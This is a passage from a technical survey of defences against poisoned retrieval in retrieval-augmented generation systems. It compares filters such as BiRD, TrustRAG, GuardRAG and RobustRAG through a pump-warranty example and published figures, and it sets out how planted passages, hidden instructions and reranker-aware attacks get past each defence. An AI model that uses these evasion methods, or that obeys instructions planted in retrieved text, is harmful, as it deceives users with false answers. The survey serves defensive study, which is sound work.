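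Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrievers and four attacks, on Natural Questions and a set of financial questions. On average, both defences reduced how often malicious documents were retrieved. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask did less damage to normal search results. But the attacks added text to unrelated documents, which left plenty of harmless text for RAGPart to average. The researchers also measured only retrieval, so the results don't show how often the generator would have given a false answer.

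### BiRD: searching in both directions

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 20 passages for the user's question, then uses each passage as a new query and compares the resulting ranking with the original. A planted passage tends to lie close to the question, often next to other planted passages, so its ranking resembles the question's. Legitimate passages cover more varied subjects, and their rankings differ more.

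BiRD measures the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of passages that appear in both rankings, and *d* is the difference between a passage's positions in them. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. BiRD then combines the agreement with the passage's similarity to the question:

score = s(q, p) / (1 − ρ)

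BiRD removes passages that score above 2.5. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.80 and an agreement of 0.75 scores 3.2 and is removed. A legitimate passage with a similarity of 0.63 and an agreement of 0.10 scores 0.7 and stays. But BiRD also removes a legitimate passage that closely matches the question, with a similarity of 0.80 and an agreement of 0.70, because it scores about 2.7.

Gao and colleagues tested BiRD on the three usual question sets with three retrievers and three generators. PoisonedRAG succeeded 75–95% of the time without a defence and 6–51% with BiRD. When there was no attack, BiRD lowered the accuracy of the answers by an average of 11 percentage points, and by 22 in the worst case, which is a lot to lose if attacks are rare. BiRD also did little against a prompt injection attack, changing its success rate by no more than seven points in either direction.

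In the main tests, each question had five similar planted passages. Each one appears near the top of the others' rankings, which makes them easier to detect. BiRD may catch fewer attacks that plant a single passage, because there are no similar planted passages to rank it highly. The threshold also needs care, because Gao and colleagues suggest setting it with examples from existing attacks.

### Rerankers as an unplanned defence

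Operators usually add a reranker to improve search results, but it can also rank planted passages lower. Because it processes the question and passage together, it may detect that a question copied into the passage doesn't fit the surrounding text.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested this with two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, each tuned only on documents without attacks. They planted five passages per question, retrieved 100 candidates, and gave the generator the five highest-ranked. They also added the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so that a planted passage no longer gained an advantage by containing it.

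The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 500 Natural Questions queries with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, with the question copied | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, tuned to a retriever | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as ordinary prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
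| Hidden instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False text without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Yang and colleagues' attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

Under the first PoisonedRAG attack, MiniLM cut the share of planted passages among the five that reached the generator from 91% to 24%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM and 41.4% with ELECTRA. Such a gain is unusual for a defence, since most filters remove some useful text.

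The false text that didn't contain the question lost much less of its effect than most of the other attacks. This suggests that the defence works largely by cancelling the advantage of a copied question. The comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from adding the question to every candidate, tuning the reranker, or considering 100 passages instead of five. An operator who only installs a standard reranker may get less protection, since Confundo lost little of its effect against one.

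*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports that existing attacks become much less effective when the system splits documents and reranks the results. Its own attack, designed for both steps, succeeded far more often.

Yang and colleagues' attack shows that a reranker can offer much less protection when the attack takes it into account. With access to the reranker's parameters, the attack succeeded 50–59% of the time on MS-MARCO and 68–89% on HotpotQA, depending on the generator and reranker. An attacker doesn't necessarily need the operator's exact reranker, since an attack tuned to MiniLM still succeeded 65.8% of the time against ELECTRA on HotpotQA. A single planted passage was enough for 58.6% of Natural Questions queries and 31.6% of MS-MARCO queries.

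A perplexity filter wouldn't easily catch these passages. The version written without access to the reranker had an average perplexity of 55 on Natural Questions, compared with 32 for legitimate text. The two groups overlapped so much that any threshold would either miss many planted passages or remove many legitimate ones.

### A false page with no trace

Suppose someone who can edit a supplier's website changes "five years" to "two years" in the warranty terms for the P40 pump. The page was already relevant to the question, so the attacker doesn't need to garble its words or paste in the question. The page's perplexity barely changes, and its two halves still read alike. Its vector stays close to the original's, so DRS, RAGPart, RAGMask and BiRD have little to detect. A reranker may put the page first because it answers the question directly.

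Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch such a false statement, because retrievers learn what a text is about, not whether it is true. The pump company could notice the change to the warranty only with evidence from outside the page, such as an older copy of the terms or another document that still gives the term as five years.

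## Comparing retrieved passages with one another

The retriever usually returns several passages for each question, so a filter can check each one against the others. Five published defences do this. Each relies on one of two patterns: passages planted for the same question tend to resemble one another, or they contradict the legitimate ones.

Planted passages resemble one another because of how attackers work. PoisonedRAG's passages for a question, for instance, all start with that question and support the same false answer. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.309 among honest ones. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, found that planted passages were closer to one another than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 cases across three attacks and three question sets.

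The contrast can be much smaller than in Kim's figures. Using a different embedding model, Jiao and colleagues measured distances on MS-MARCO that correspond to similarities of roughly 0.93 among PoisonedRAG's passages and 0.77 among honest ones. A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Five passages about a warranty

Suppose the retriever returns five passages about the P40 pump's warranty. An attacker planted P1 and P2, which give the warranty's length as two years. H1 (the manufacturer's warranty terms), H2 (the product page) and H3 (a dealer's FAQ) give the correct length, five years. The cosine similarities in the table are invented.

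| | P1 | P2 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| P2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| H1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| H2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| H3 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The attacker then plants two more passages, P3 and P4, which push H2 and H3 out of the results.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
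| P1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| P2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| P3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| P4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| H1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The planted passages are now the majority. This helps a filter that flags passages that closely resemble one another, but it undermines one that accepts whatever most passages say.

### TrustRAG: two groups, then the model's memory

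*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with two stages. The first uses K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups around central points. TrustRAG always uses two groups. It then applies a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.25. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The paper doesn't specify how the thresholds combine. The simplest reading is that TrustRAG removes a group if its passages exceed both.

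In the first case, K-means would separate P1 and P2 from the honest pages. The planted pair has a similarity of 0.92, so TrustRAG removes it if the wording also overlaps enough. The honest pages have an average similarity of only 0.62, so TrustRAG keeps them. In the second case, the four planted passages have an average similarity of about 0.91, so TrustRAG removes them and keeps H1, even though they outnumber it.

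A single planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble. K-means still makes two groups and may put the planted passage in one with legitimate pages. The word-overlap test keeps TrustRAG from discarding such a mixed group, so a single planted passage usually reaches the second stage.

In that stage, the generator first writes up to 50 words about the question from memory, or says that it doesn't know. It then merges this text with the surviving passages, under instructions to leave out any that are irrelevant, that conflict or that dictate an answer. Finally, it compares the merged text with its first text and gives the answer it considers best supported.

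The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model when the system retrieved five passages. The last column comes from a separate test of the first stage with the SimCSE embedding model.

| Planted passages | No defence | First stage only | Both stages | Honest passages removed by first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 15.0% |
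| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | – |

The first stage alone did worse with four planted passages than with three or five, and the same happened on the other two question sets. K-means may sometimes group one of the four with the only passage that was not planted, and the word-overlap test then protects that group.

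With no attack, the first stage removed 15% of clean passages on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO. Without the word-overlap test, the first stage removed about half of them on all three datasets. Used alone, the first stage lowered the Llama model's accuracy on unpoisoned Natural Questions from 71% to 65%. Adding the second stage raised accuracy to 82%.

Much of that improvement probably comes from the model's memory. The questions are about public facts, and GPT-4o answered 64–80% of them correctly without retrieving anything. On HotpotQA, where five planted passages filled almost all of the five retrieved places, TrustRAG with GPT-4o still answered 81% of the questions correctly. When Zhou and colleagues left out the text the model writes from memory, a single planted passage succeeded on 34% of Natural Questions queries with the Llama model, up from 9%. The pump company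 should expect less protection, because no public model has memorised its supplier contracts.

### RAGDefender: estimating how many to remove

RAGDefender, a defence proposed by Kim, Lee and Koo, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are hostile and then chooses which to remove. It doesn't call a language model for either step.

To make the estimate, it starts with each passage as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until two remain. This is called hierarchical clustering. The hostile group could be the smaller or the larger of the two, so RAGDefender uses keywords to decide. It picks the five words with the highest TF-IDF scores, which reward words that are frequent in a passage and rare in the others, and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. With *n* passages in total and *m* in the smaller group,

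estimate = m, if at most half of the passages contain the keywords

estimate = n − m, otherwise

If the estimate is *N*, RAGDefender then takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if *N* is 1. Each passage scores the sum of its squared similarities in those pairs:

f(i) = Σ s(i, j)²

RAGDefender removes the *N* passages with the highest scores.

In the first case, one group contains P1 and P2 and the other contains the honest pages, so *m* is 2. If only the planted passages share the keywords, the estimate is 2. P1 and P2 are the most similar pair, and RAGDefender removes both.

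But the keywords could also be words like "P40", "warranty" and "years", which appear in all five passages. TF-IDF makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Kim and colleagues' example about the capital of France, "France" is one of the top words even though every passage contains it. The estimate for the warranty question would then be 5 − 2, or 3. The three most similar pairs are P1 with P2, H1 with H2, and H1 with H3. P1 and P2 score 0.85 each and H1 scores 0.82, so RAGDefender removes H1, the manufacturer's warranty terms, along with the two planted passages.

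With four planted passages, the smaller group contains only H1. If the planted passages share the keywords, the estimate is 4, the six most similar pairs all consist of planted passages, and RAGDefender removes all four. If the attacker varies the wording so that only two planted passages contain enough keywords, the estimate falls to 1. RAGDefender then removes either P3 or P4, and the other three planted passages reach the generator with H1.

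When a question needs facts from several passages, RAGDefender estimates *N* differently, because the legitimate passages cover different subjects. It calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, then sets *N* to the number of passages for which both figures are above the overall level.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against far more planted passages than most studies use. For each Natural Questions query, they added between five and 30 planted passages to one passage with the right answer and four irrelevant ones. With RAGDefender running, PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-4o 8% of the time with five planted passages and 3% with 20 or 30. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 planted passages, RAGDefender cut the success rate from 89% to 2%. But the attack still succeeded 82% of the time against a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, when there were 100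 planted passages for every legitimate one.

The figures for honest passages are harder to reconcile. With five planted passages per question, RAGDefender wrongly grouped honest passages with hostile ones in only 0.54% of cases. With 20, it caught an average of 18.8 planted passages (94%) but estimated that there were 21.4. Since it removes as many passages as it estimates were planted, it must have discarded about 2.6 of the five honest ones on average. The clustering method also always puts at least one passage in the smaller group, so it removes at least one even when there is no attack.

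Judging by accuracy, these losses seem to have done little harm in the tests. Without an attack, RAGDefender classified the passage with the right answer as legitimate 97% of the time on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and didn't measurably change with the other models. However, most of the legitimate passages in this test were irrelevant, so the generator could lose several without losing the answer. Performance could also be inconsistent when the system retrieved more than ten passages.

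### GuardRAG: a threshold for each question

A similarity threshold that works for one question can be too strict or too loose for another, so GuardRAG sets a new threshold for each question. It first retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five, which makes it more likely that legitimate evidence is left after filtering. If two passages have a similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.

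GuardRAG then finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine similarity *s* are related by

distance = √(2 − 2s)

GuardRAG sorts the distances between retrieved passages, finds the largest gap between consecutive values, and sets the threshold at the middle of that gap. It then uses hierarchical clustering to merge groups whose average distance from each other is below the threshold. If the threshold exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG forms no groups. Jiao and colleagues set this limit at 80% of the average distance between honest passages in a sample of 300 questions.

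Only groups of three or more can be removed. GuardRAG scores each one and discards the group with the highest score:

suspicion = similarity to the question × log(size + 1) / spread

The similarity is measured from the group's centre, and the spread is the passages' average distance from that centre. Large, tight groups close to the question therefore score highest.

In the warranty example with two planted passages, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.40, 0.40, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.87. The threshold is 0.61, so P1 and P2 form a group, but GuardRAG keeps them because there are only two. With four planted passages the threshold is 0.67, and GuardRAG removes all four. An attacker who plants one or two passages, as in CorruptRAG and InceptionRAG, can stay below the minimum group size that GuardRAG removes.

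Jiao and colleagues planted five passages per question and tested 100 questions from each set. The table gives attack success averaged over six generators, then the shares of planted and legitimate passages that GuardRAG removed. The PoisonCraft attack combines a fixed template with common keywords and a string of tokens tuned to the retriever.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
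|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 0.8% / 100% / 6% | 4.0% / 100% / 3% | 8.0% / 95% / 10% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 5.7% / 98% / 2% | 6.0% / 99% / 1% | 16.2% / 87% / 8% |
| PoisonCraft | 4.5% / 98% / 0% | 2.2% / 99% / 0% | 2.7% / 99% / 1% |

For comparison, PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever succeeded 23–40% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and 77–87% against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

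Without the filter, retrieving more passages barely reduced attack success. On HotpotQA with three planted passages and Llama 2, going from five passages to ten lowered it from 76% to 74%. With the filter, the same increase lowered attack success from 8% to 3% and raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. When the filter removes three planted passages from five, the generator has at most two left, and these may not contain the answer.

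### ReliabilityRAG and SeCon-RAG: looking for contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, checks passages for contradictions rather than similarity. It builds a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two that contradict each other. A language model trained to recognise contradictions can identify these pairs. ReliabilityRAG then searches for a large set of passages with no lines between them, favouring those the retriever ranked higher, and sends that set to the generator.

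Two planted passages, P1 and P2, each contradict all three honest pages, which gives six lines. The largest consistent set is H1, H2 and H3, so the filter removes the planted pair. With four planted passages, the largest consistent set is P1 to P4, so the filter removes the manufacturer's terms. Ranking doesn't help if the planted passages also rank highest, as they often do when they contain the question.

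An attacker doesn't always need a majority of the passages. Suppose H3 is an installation guide that never mentions the warranty. It contradicts neither side, so it forms a consistent set of three with the two planted passages, and another with H1 and H2. The ranking then breaks the tie, probably in the attacker's favour. If H2 doesn't mention the warranty either, the planted passages belong to a consistent set of four, while the set containing H1 has only three. This is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues often found fewer than three supporting passages in the top five.

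ReliabilityRAG has a mathematical guarantee, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, note that the guarantee assumes a limit on how much of the evidence the attacker has corrupted. Jiao and colleagues compared defences and showed how protection can fail as the number of planted passages grows. They gave each defence the same ten candidates and attacked GPT-4o with PoisonedRAG.

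| Question set | Three planted: no defence | Three planted: ReliabilityRAG | Five planted: no defence | Five planted: ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22% | 14% | 40% | 37% |
| HotpotQA | 32% | 16% | 30% | 46% |
| MS-MARCO | 22% | 20% | 23% | 40% |

With five planted passages, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded more often with ReliabilityRAG than without it on two of the three sets. GPT-4o may have answered better when it weighed the conflicting passages itself than when the filter had already removed one side. ReliabilityRAG did help the Llama 2 model, which was far easier to fool, cutting attack success from 77–87% to 30–48%. These tests come from a paper proposing a competing defence, so they may not show ReliabilityRAG at its best.

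Contradiction checks can also remove honest passages. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt this kind of filter, it removed 42% of them. The checks can miss attacks too. Each of InceptionRAG's two passages leaves part of the false claim unstated, so it may not directly contradict an honest page.

SeCon-RAG, which Si and colleagues also published in 2025, combines the two approaches. It filters passages by meaning and by cluster, then checks the remaining evidence for conflicts before the generator answers. The filtering can reduce a majority of planted passages before the conflict check compares claims. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, with five planted passages and five retrieved, PoisonedRAG succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence and 2–3% with SeCon-RAG. TrustRAG did equally well, which isn't surprising because the tests used the same K-means and word-overlap filter in both.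 That filter depends on the planted passages looking alike. Chen and colleagues' own attack varies the passages' style, and it succeeded 20–30% of the time against SeCon-RAG even without access to the retriever.

### Honest passages that agree

The second similarity table could also describe an honest majority. If four dealers had copied the manufacturer's correct warranty terms with small changes, and only the fifth page were planted, the similarities could be exactly the same. TrustRAG's first stage, RAGDefender and GuardRAG could then remove the four honest pages and leave the planted one. ReliabilityRAG would get this case right for the same reason that it failed with four planted passages.

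Jiao and colleagues measured this problem by adding copies of correct passages to a corpus that had not been attacked. GuardRAG removes duplicates before clustering, so accuracy stayed at 90% with near-identical copies, although the filter discarded 27.2% of legitimate passages. With paraphrases, the filter discarded 35.6% and accuracy fell to 72%. The paraphrases were different enough to pass the duplicate check but similar enough to form a suspicious group.

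The same thing can happen during an attack. One MS-MARCO question asks which county contains Macungie, a town in Pennsylvania. GuardRAG retrieved five planted passages that named Montgomery County, four genuine ones that correctly named Lehigh County, and an advertisement for rented flats. The advertisement was so unlike the rest that the largest gap in the distances fell between it and the other nine passages. This put the threshold at 0.697, just under the limit of 0.702. GuardRAG treated all nine as one group and removed them, leaving only the advertisement. The generator still answered correctly, presumably from its training data, but it couldn't do that for a question about an internal document.

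A company's files probably contain many such groups. Contracts reuse clauses, successive versions of a manual share most of their text, and several reports may quote the same test result. A filter tuned on Wikipedia passages could therefore remove more legitimate text from a shared drive than the published rates suggest.

### Honest passages that disagree

Legitimate sources can also contradict one another because a fact has changed. Suppose the manufacturer shortens the P40's warranty from five years to three for pumps sold from January. The new notice is correct, but four older pages still list five years. ReliabilityRAG would keep the four older pages and discard the notice. A clustering filter might remove the older pages because their wording is so similar, which would leave the right answer only by luck.

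TrustRAG's second stage has a related weakness, because the generator compares the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, which may be older than the documents. If its training data included the five-year warranty from the manufacturer's public website, it may reject the new notice as unreliable.

Making an exception for pages that announce a change would help attackers, because CorruptRAG's planted passages also announce a change. A genuine notice from the manufacturer and a forged one would produce much the same similarity scores and contradictions. To tell them apart, the pump company would need its own records of who supplied each page and when it entered the index, since an attacker can write any name or date in the page itself.

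## Testing passages by their effect on the answer

A planted passage has to change the answer to do harm, however ordinary its wording. Some defences therefore run the generator and measure how each passage affects the answer. This could in principle catch the supplier's page where someone changed "five years" to "two years". But legitimate passages change answers too, so these defences also need a way to separate harmful from useful influence.

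### RobustRAG: a vote among separate answers

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits how much any one hostile passage can affect the answer, without trying to identify which passages are hostile. The generator answers the question from each passage separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. Software then combines the answers by counting keywords.

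Suppose a user asks how long the P40 pump's warranty lasts, and the retriever returns five passages. An attacker planted one of them, P1. H1 to H3 give the correct length, and H4 is an installation guide that doesn't mention the warranty.

| Passage | Answer from that passage alone | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Two years | two years |
| H1 | Five years | five years |
| H2 | Five years | five years |
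| H3 | Five years from the purchase date | five years, purchase date |
| H4 | I don't know | none |

RobustRAG keeps a keyword if its count reaches a threshold:

threshold = min(α × n, β)

Here *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer, and the operator chooses α and β. Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers from ten passages. With only five passages, an α of 0.2 would keep every keyword, so this example uses 0.4. Four passages produced an answer, so the threshold is 1.6. "Five years" has a count of 3 and stays, while "two years" and "purchase date" each have a count of 1 and are removed. The generator then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords.

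Repeating "two years" a hundred times in P1 wouldn't help the attacker, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count. The attacker would do better to plant a second passage. If P2 replaces H4, five passages produce answers and the threshold rises to 2, but "two years" now has a count of 2, so the generator receives both "five years" and "two years" with no basis for choosing between them. With four planted passages and only H1 left, "two years" is the only keyword that survives.

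Keyword counting loses too much detail when the answer is a paragraph, so RobustRAG has a second method that works one token at a time. For each passage, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If four genuine passages give "five" a total of 3.1 and "two" a total of 0.4, one planted passage can add at most 1 to "two", so "five" still has the higher total. When the gap between the two leading tokens is too small, the system can use the token the generator would have written without any passages. This method needs the generator's token probabilities, whereas the keyword method needs only its answers.

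### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG provides a certificate, which is a proof that the answer to a particular test question stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a given number of passages. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the models and the question, and can place the passages anywhere in the ranking.

In the warranty example, an attacker who adds one passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one and leaves, say, H1 to H4. Whatever the attacker writes, "five years" survives the vote and "two years" doesn't, but "purchase date" survives only if the attacker's passage repeats it. The generator can therefore receive only two sets of keywords, and the researchers run it on both. If it answers "five years" each time, they certify the question. Each additional keyword that the attacker can switch on or off doubles the number of sets, and the researchers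 give up on a question with more than 15 such keywords.

The procedure requires the correct answer and passages known to be honest, so the pump company can use it to measure how robust a system is on test questions, but not to check whether today's answer is safe.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each set, using ten passages from Google Search, one of them hostile. They certified 26–38% of the short-answer questions and 69–71% of the multiple-choice ones. The remaining questions have no proof either way, and many of their answers may survive real attacks. When the attacks were run, prompt injection succeeded 66–97% of the time on short-answer questions without the defence, and neither injection nor false text succeeded more than 15% of the time with it. When there was no attack, the keyword method had almost no effect on accuracy, but the token method lowered it by seven points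 in one test.

The certified share falls as the attacker controls more passages, and reaches zero at five out of ten. At that point the honest passages can't outnumber the hostile ones, and a majority is the only basis a vote has for picking the right answer. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph depends on the same kind of majority. An honest passage also counts only if it contains the answer, so H4 gives no protection. If supporting passages are as scarce as Zhang and colleagues found, two planted passages could be enough to remove the guarantee.

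The certificate covers only the text of the answer. If one passage contains an instruction to add a link, the link appears in only one answer and the vote removes it. But if the generator can use tools while it reads that passage, it might send an email before the vote takes place.

### PRA-RAG: picking a typical subset

RobustRAG's main drawback is that it runs the generator once per passage and, in the keyword version, once more at the end. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) moves the vote into embedding space, so the generator runs only once.

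PRA-RAG retrieves more passages than it needs and forms every possible subset of three, which gives 56 subsets if it retrieves eight passages. It joins the three passages' vectors end to end to give each subset a single vector. For each subset, it then finds the smallest angle around that vector that takes in more than half of all the subsets. It chooses the subset with the smallest such angle, which is the most typical. Finally, it averages the vectors of the three chosen passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the generator.

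This works if more than half of the subsets contain no planted passage. With *K* retrieved passages, *m* of them planted, and subsets of size *n*, the condition is

C(K − m, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight passages and subsets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 clean subsets out of 56, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers a single planted passage. With twelve passages it covers two, since 120 of the 220 subsets are still clean. The main experiments set the share of planted passages at 20%, or 1.6 out of eight, so any test that rounded this up to two fell outside the guarantee.

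PRA-RAG's guarantee is also much weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far an attack can turn the averaged vector, but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. Against PoisonedRAG with the Mistral-7B model, the average limit was 1.23 to 1.37 radians, or about 70 to 78 degrees. That is close to 90 degrees, where two texts have a cosine similarity of zero, so an attack could stay within the limit and still change the subject. Even a tight limit might not protect the answer about the warranty, because changing "five" to "two" barely moves a passage's vector.

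The table compares the two defences against PoisonedRAG in Tan and colleagues' own tests. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the share of correct answers under attack.

| Generator and question set | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 46% / 26% | 9% / 66% | 1% / 62% |
| Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 18% / 33% | 12% / 66% | 1% / 63% |
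| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 48% / 17% | 24% / 56% | 3% / 37% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 45% / 31% | 8% / 40% | 1% / 49% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS-MARCO | 33% / 35% | 7% / 40% | 1% / 68% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 43% / 23% | 10% / 31% | 0% / 49% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks in every test, although its weaker guarantee doesn't explain why. But with Mistral, it gave fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. An operator whose model accepts only text can't use an averaged vector and would have to give the model the three chosen passages instead. The attack succeeded against that version 2–13% of the time.

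### Leaving out one passage at a time

A more direct test is to remove a passage and check whether the answer changes. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), a different defence from the perplexity filter of the same name described earlier, uses this test as its second layer. Its first layer is a retriever trained to rank false rewrites of genuine passages below the originals.

The generator answers once from all *k* passages and then *k* more times, with a different passage missing each time. For each passage *i*, the software calculates

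score(i) = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, H(all) − H(without i))

sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the answer generated with all the passages and the answer generated without passage *i*. H is entropy, a measure of the generator's uncertainty, which the software estimates from the probabilities of the tokens the generator wrote. A passage scores highly if removing it changes the answer or makes the generator more certain. The software discards the highest-scoring passage.

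Suppose P1 is the only hostile passage and the generator bases its answer on it. Removing P1 changes the answer from "two years" to "five years". If the two answers have a similarity of 0.70 and the entropy falls from 0.9 to 0.3, P1 scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.60. Removing any other passage does not change the answer, so the others score close to zero.

The test fails when the attacker plants P2 with the same message.

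| Passage left out | Answer if only P1 is hostile | Answer if P1 and P2 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | two years | two years |
| P1 | five years | two years |
| P2 | not present | two years |
| Any honest passage | two years | two years |

When the software removes P1, P2 still supplies the false answer, and vice versa, so both score close to zero. Removing both together would reveal them, but five passages form ten pairs and ten passages form 45, and each pair needs another run of the generator. Kumar and colleagues propose removing the top-scoring passage and repeating the test on the rest. They haven't yet measured how well this works, and it can help only if the first round happens to remove a hostile passage.

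Two planted passages that depend on each other, like InceptionRAG's, should be easier to catch, because removing either one changes the answer.

Honest passages can also score highly. If only the manufacturer's terms give the warranty's length, removing them changes the answer from "five years" to "I don't know". If those answers have a similarity of 0.2, the terms would score at least 0.8, more than P1. Kumar and colleagues argue that removing a hostile passage makes the generator more certain, while removing an honest one doesn't. But only the second part of the score reflects this difference in certainty, while the first part counts any change in the answer.

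Some evidence also counts against the assumption about certainty. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave its tokens higher probabilities when its context contained planted passages, and varied its answers less across ten attempts. If that holds generally, removing a planted passage would often make the generator less certain, and in those cases the second part of the score would be zero.

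Kumar and colleagues cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions to zero in every configuration they defended. Without the defence, however, attacks on the two embedding-based retrievers had succeeded only 3–10% of the time. Each test had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, so the defence had at most 19 successful attacks to prevent in any one test. The planted texts were rewrites of genuine passages and were probably weaker than PoisonedRAG's. The share of questions for which the right passage was among the five retrieved also fell, from 31.8% to 27.4% in the worst case.

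### Attention on one passage

An operator that runs the generator on its own hardware can look for a passage's influence inside the model, for example in its attention weights, without generating extra answers. As the generator writes each token, it assigns every earlier token a weight that sets how much information it takes from that token. These weights are only a rough guide to what caused the answer, but a model that copies "two years" from P1 usually gives those words a lot of weight.

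Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, turn this into the AV Filter. It averages the attention weights over all parts of the model and adds them up for each passage, counting either every token or only the five or ten with the most weight. It then converts the totals into percentages and calculates their variance. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and checks again, until it reaches a limit on removals that the operator sets or the variance is no longer above 26.2.

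If ten passages share the attention evenly, each gets 10% and the variance is zero. If P1 gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each, the variance is 36 and the filter removes P1. If P1 gets 22%, the variance is 16 and P1 stays. If two planted passages get 20% each and the other eight get 7.5% each, the variance is 25, just under the threshold, although the pair has 40% of the attention.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the filter works only if hostile passages are a minority and at least two honest passages support the right answer. If only one honest passage contained the right answer, it would attract attention just as P1 does.

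They planted one passage among ten and tested five generators. With two of the generators, the filter removed the planted passage in 47–100% of cases, depending on the attack, the question set and the number of tokens counted. They also tested the filter with GPT-4o. Its attention weights aren't public, so they ran the same passages through Mistral-7B and used that model's attention weights instead. On questions about recent news, the filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o from 27% to 9–11%. It also reduced accuracy on the same questions without an attack, from 70% to 62–63%.

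That loss results partly from how Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold, which is the average variance of clean contexts plus one standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean contexts exceed the threshold and lose at least one legitimate passage. Kumar and Sahaym list the filter's published false-positive rates as 5–45%. Choudhary and colleagues accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, since losing one legitimate passage rarely matters when the others agree with it. This is reasonable for a web search that returns ten pages on the same event, but less so for a company drive where only one file contains the answer.

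Ren and colleagues use the same signal in D-SCAN, which measures how evenly the generator spreads its attention. They divide each passage's attention by its length, convert the results into shares *w*, and calculate

H = −Σ w × log w

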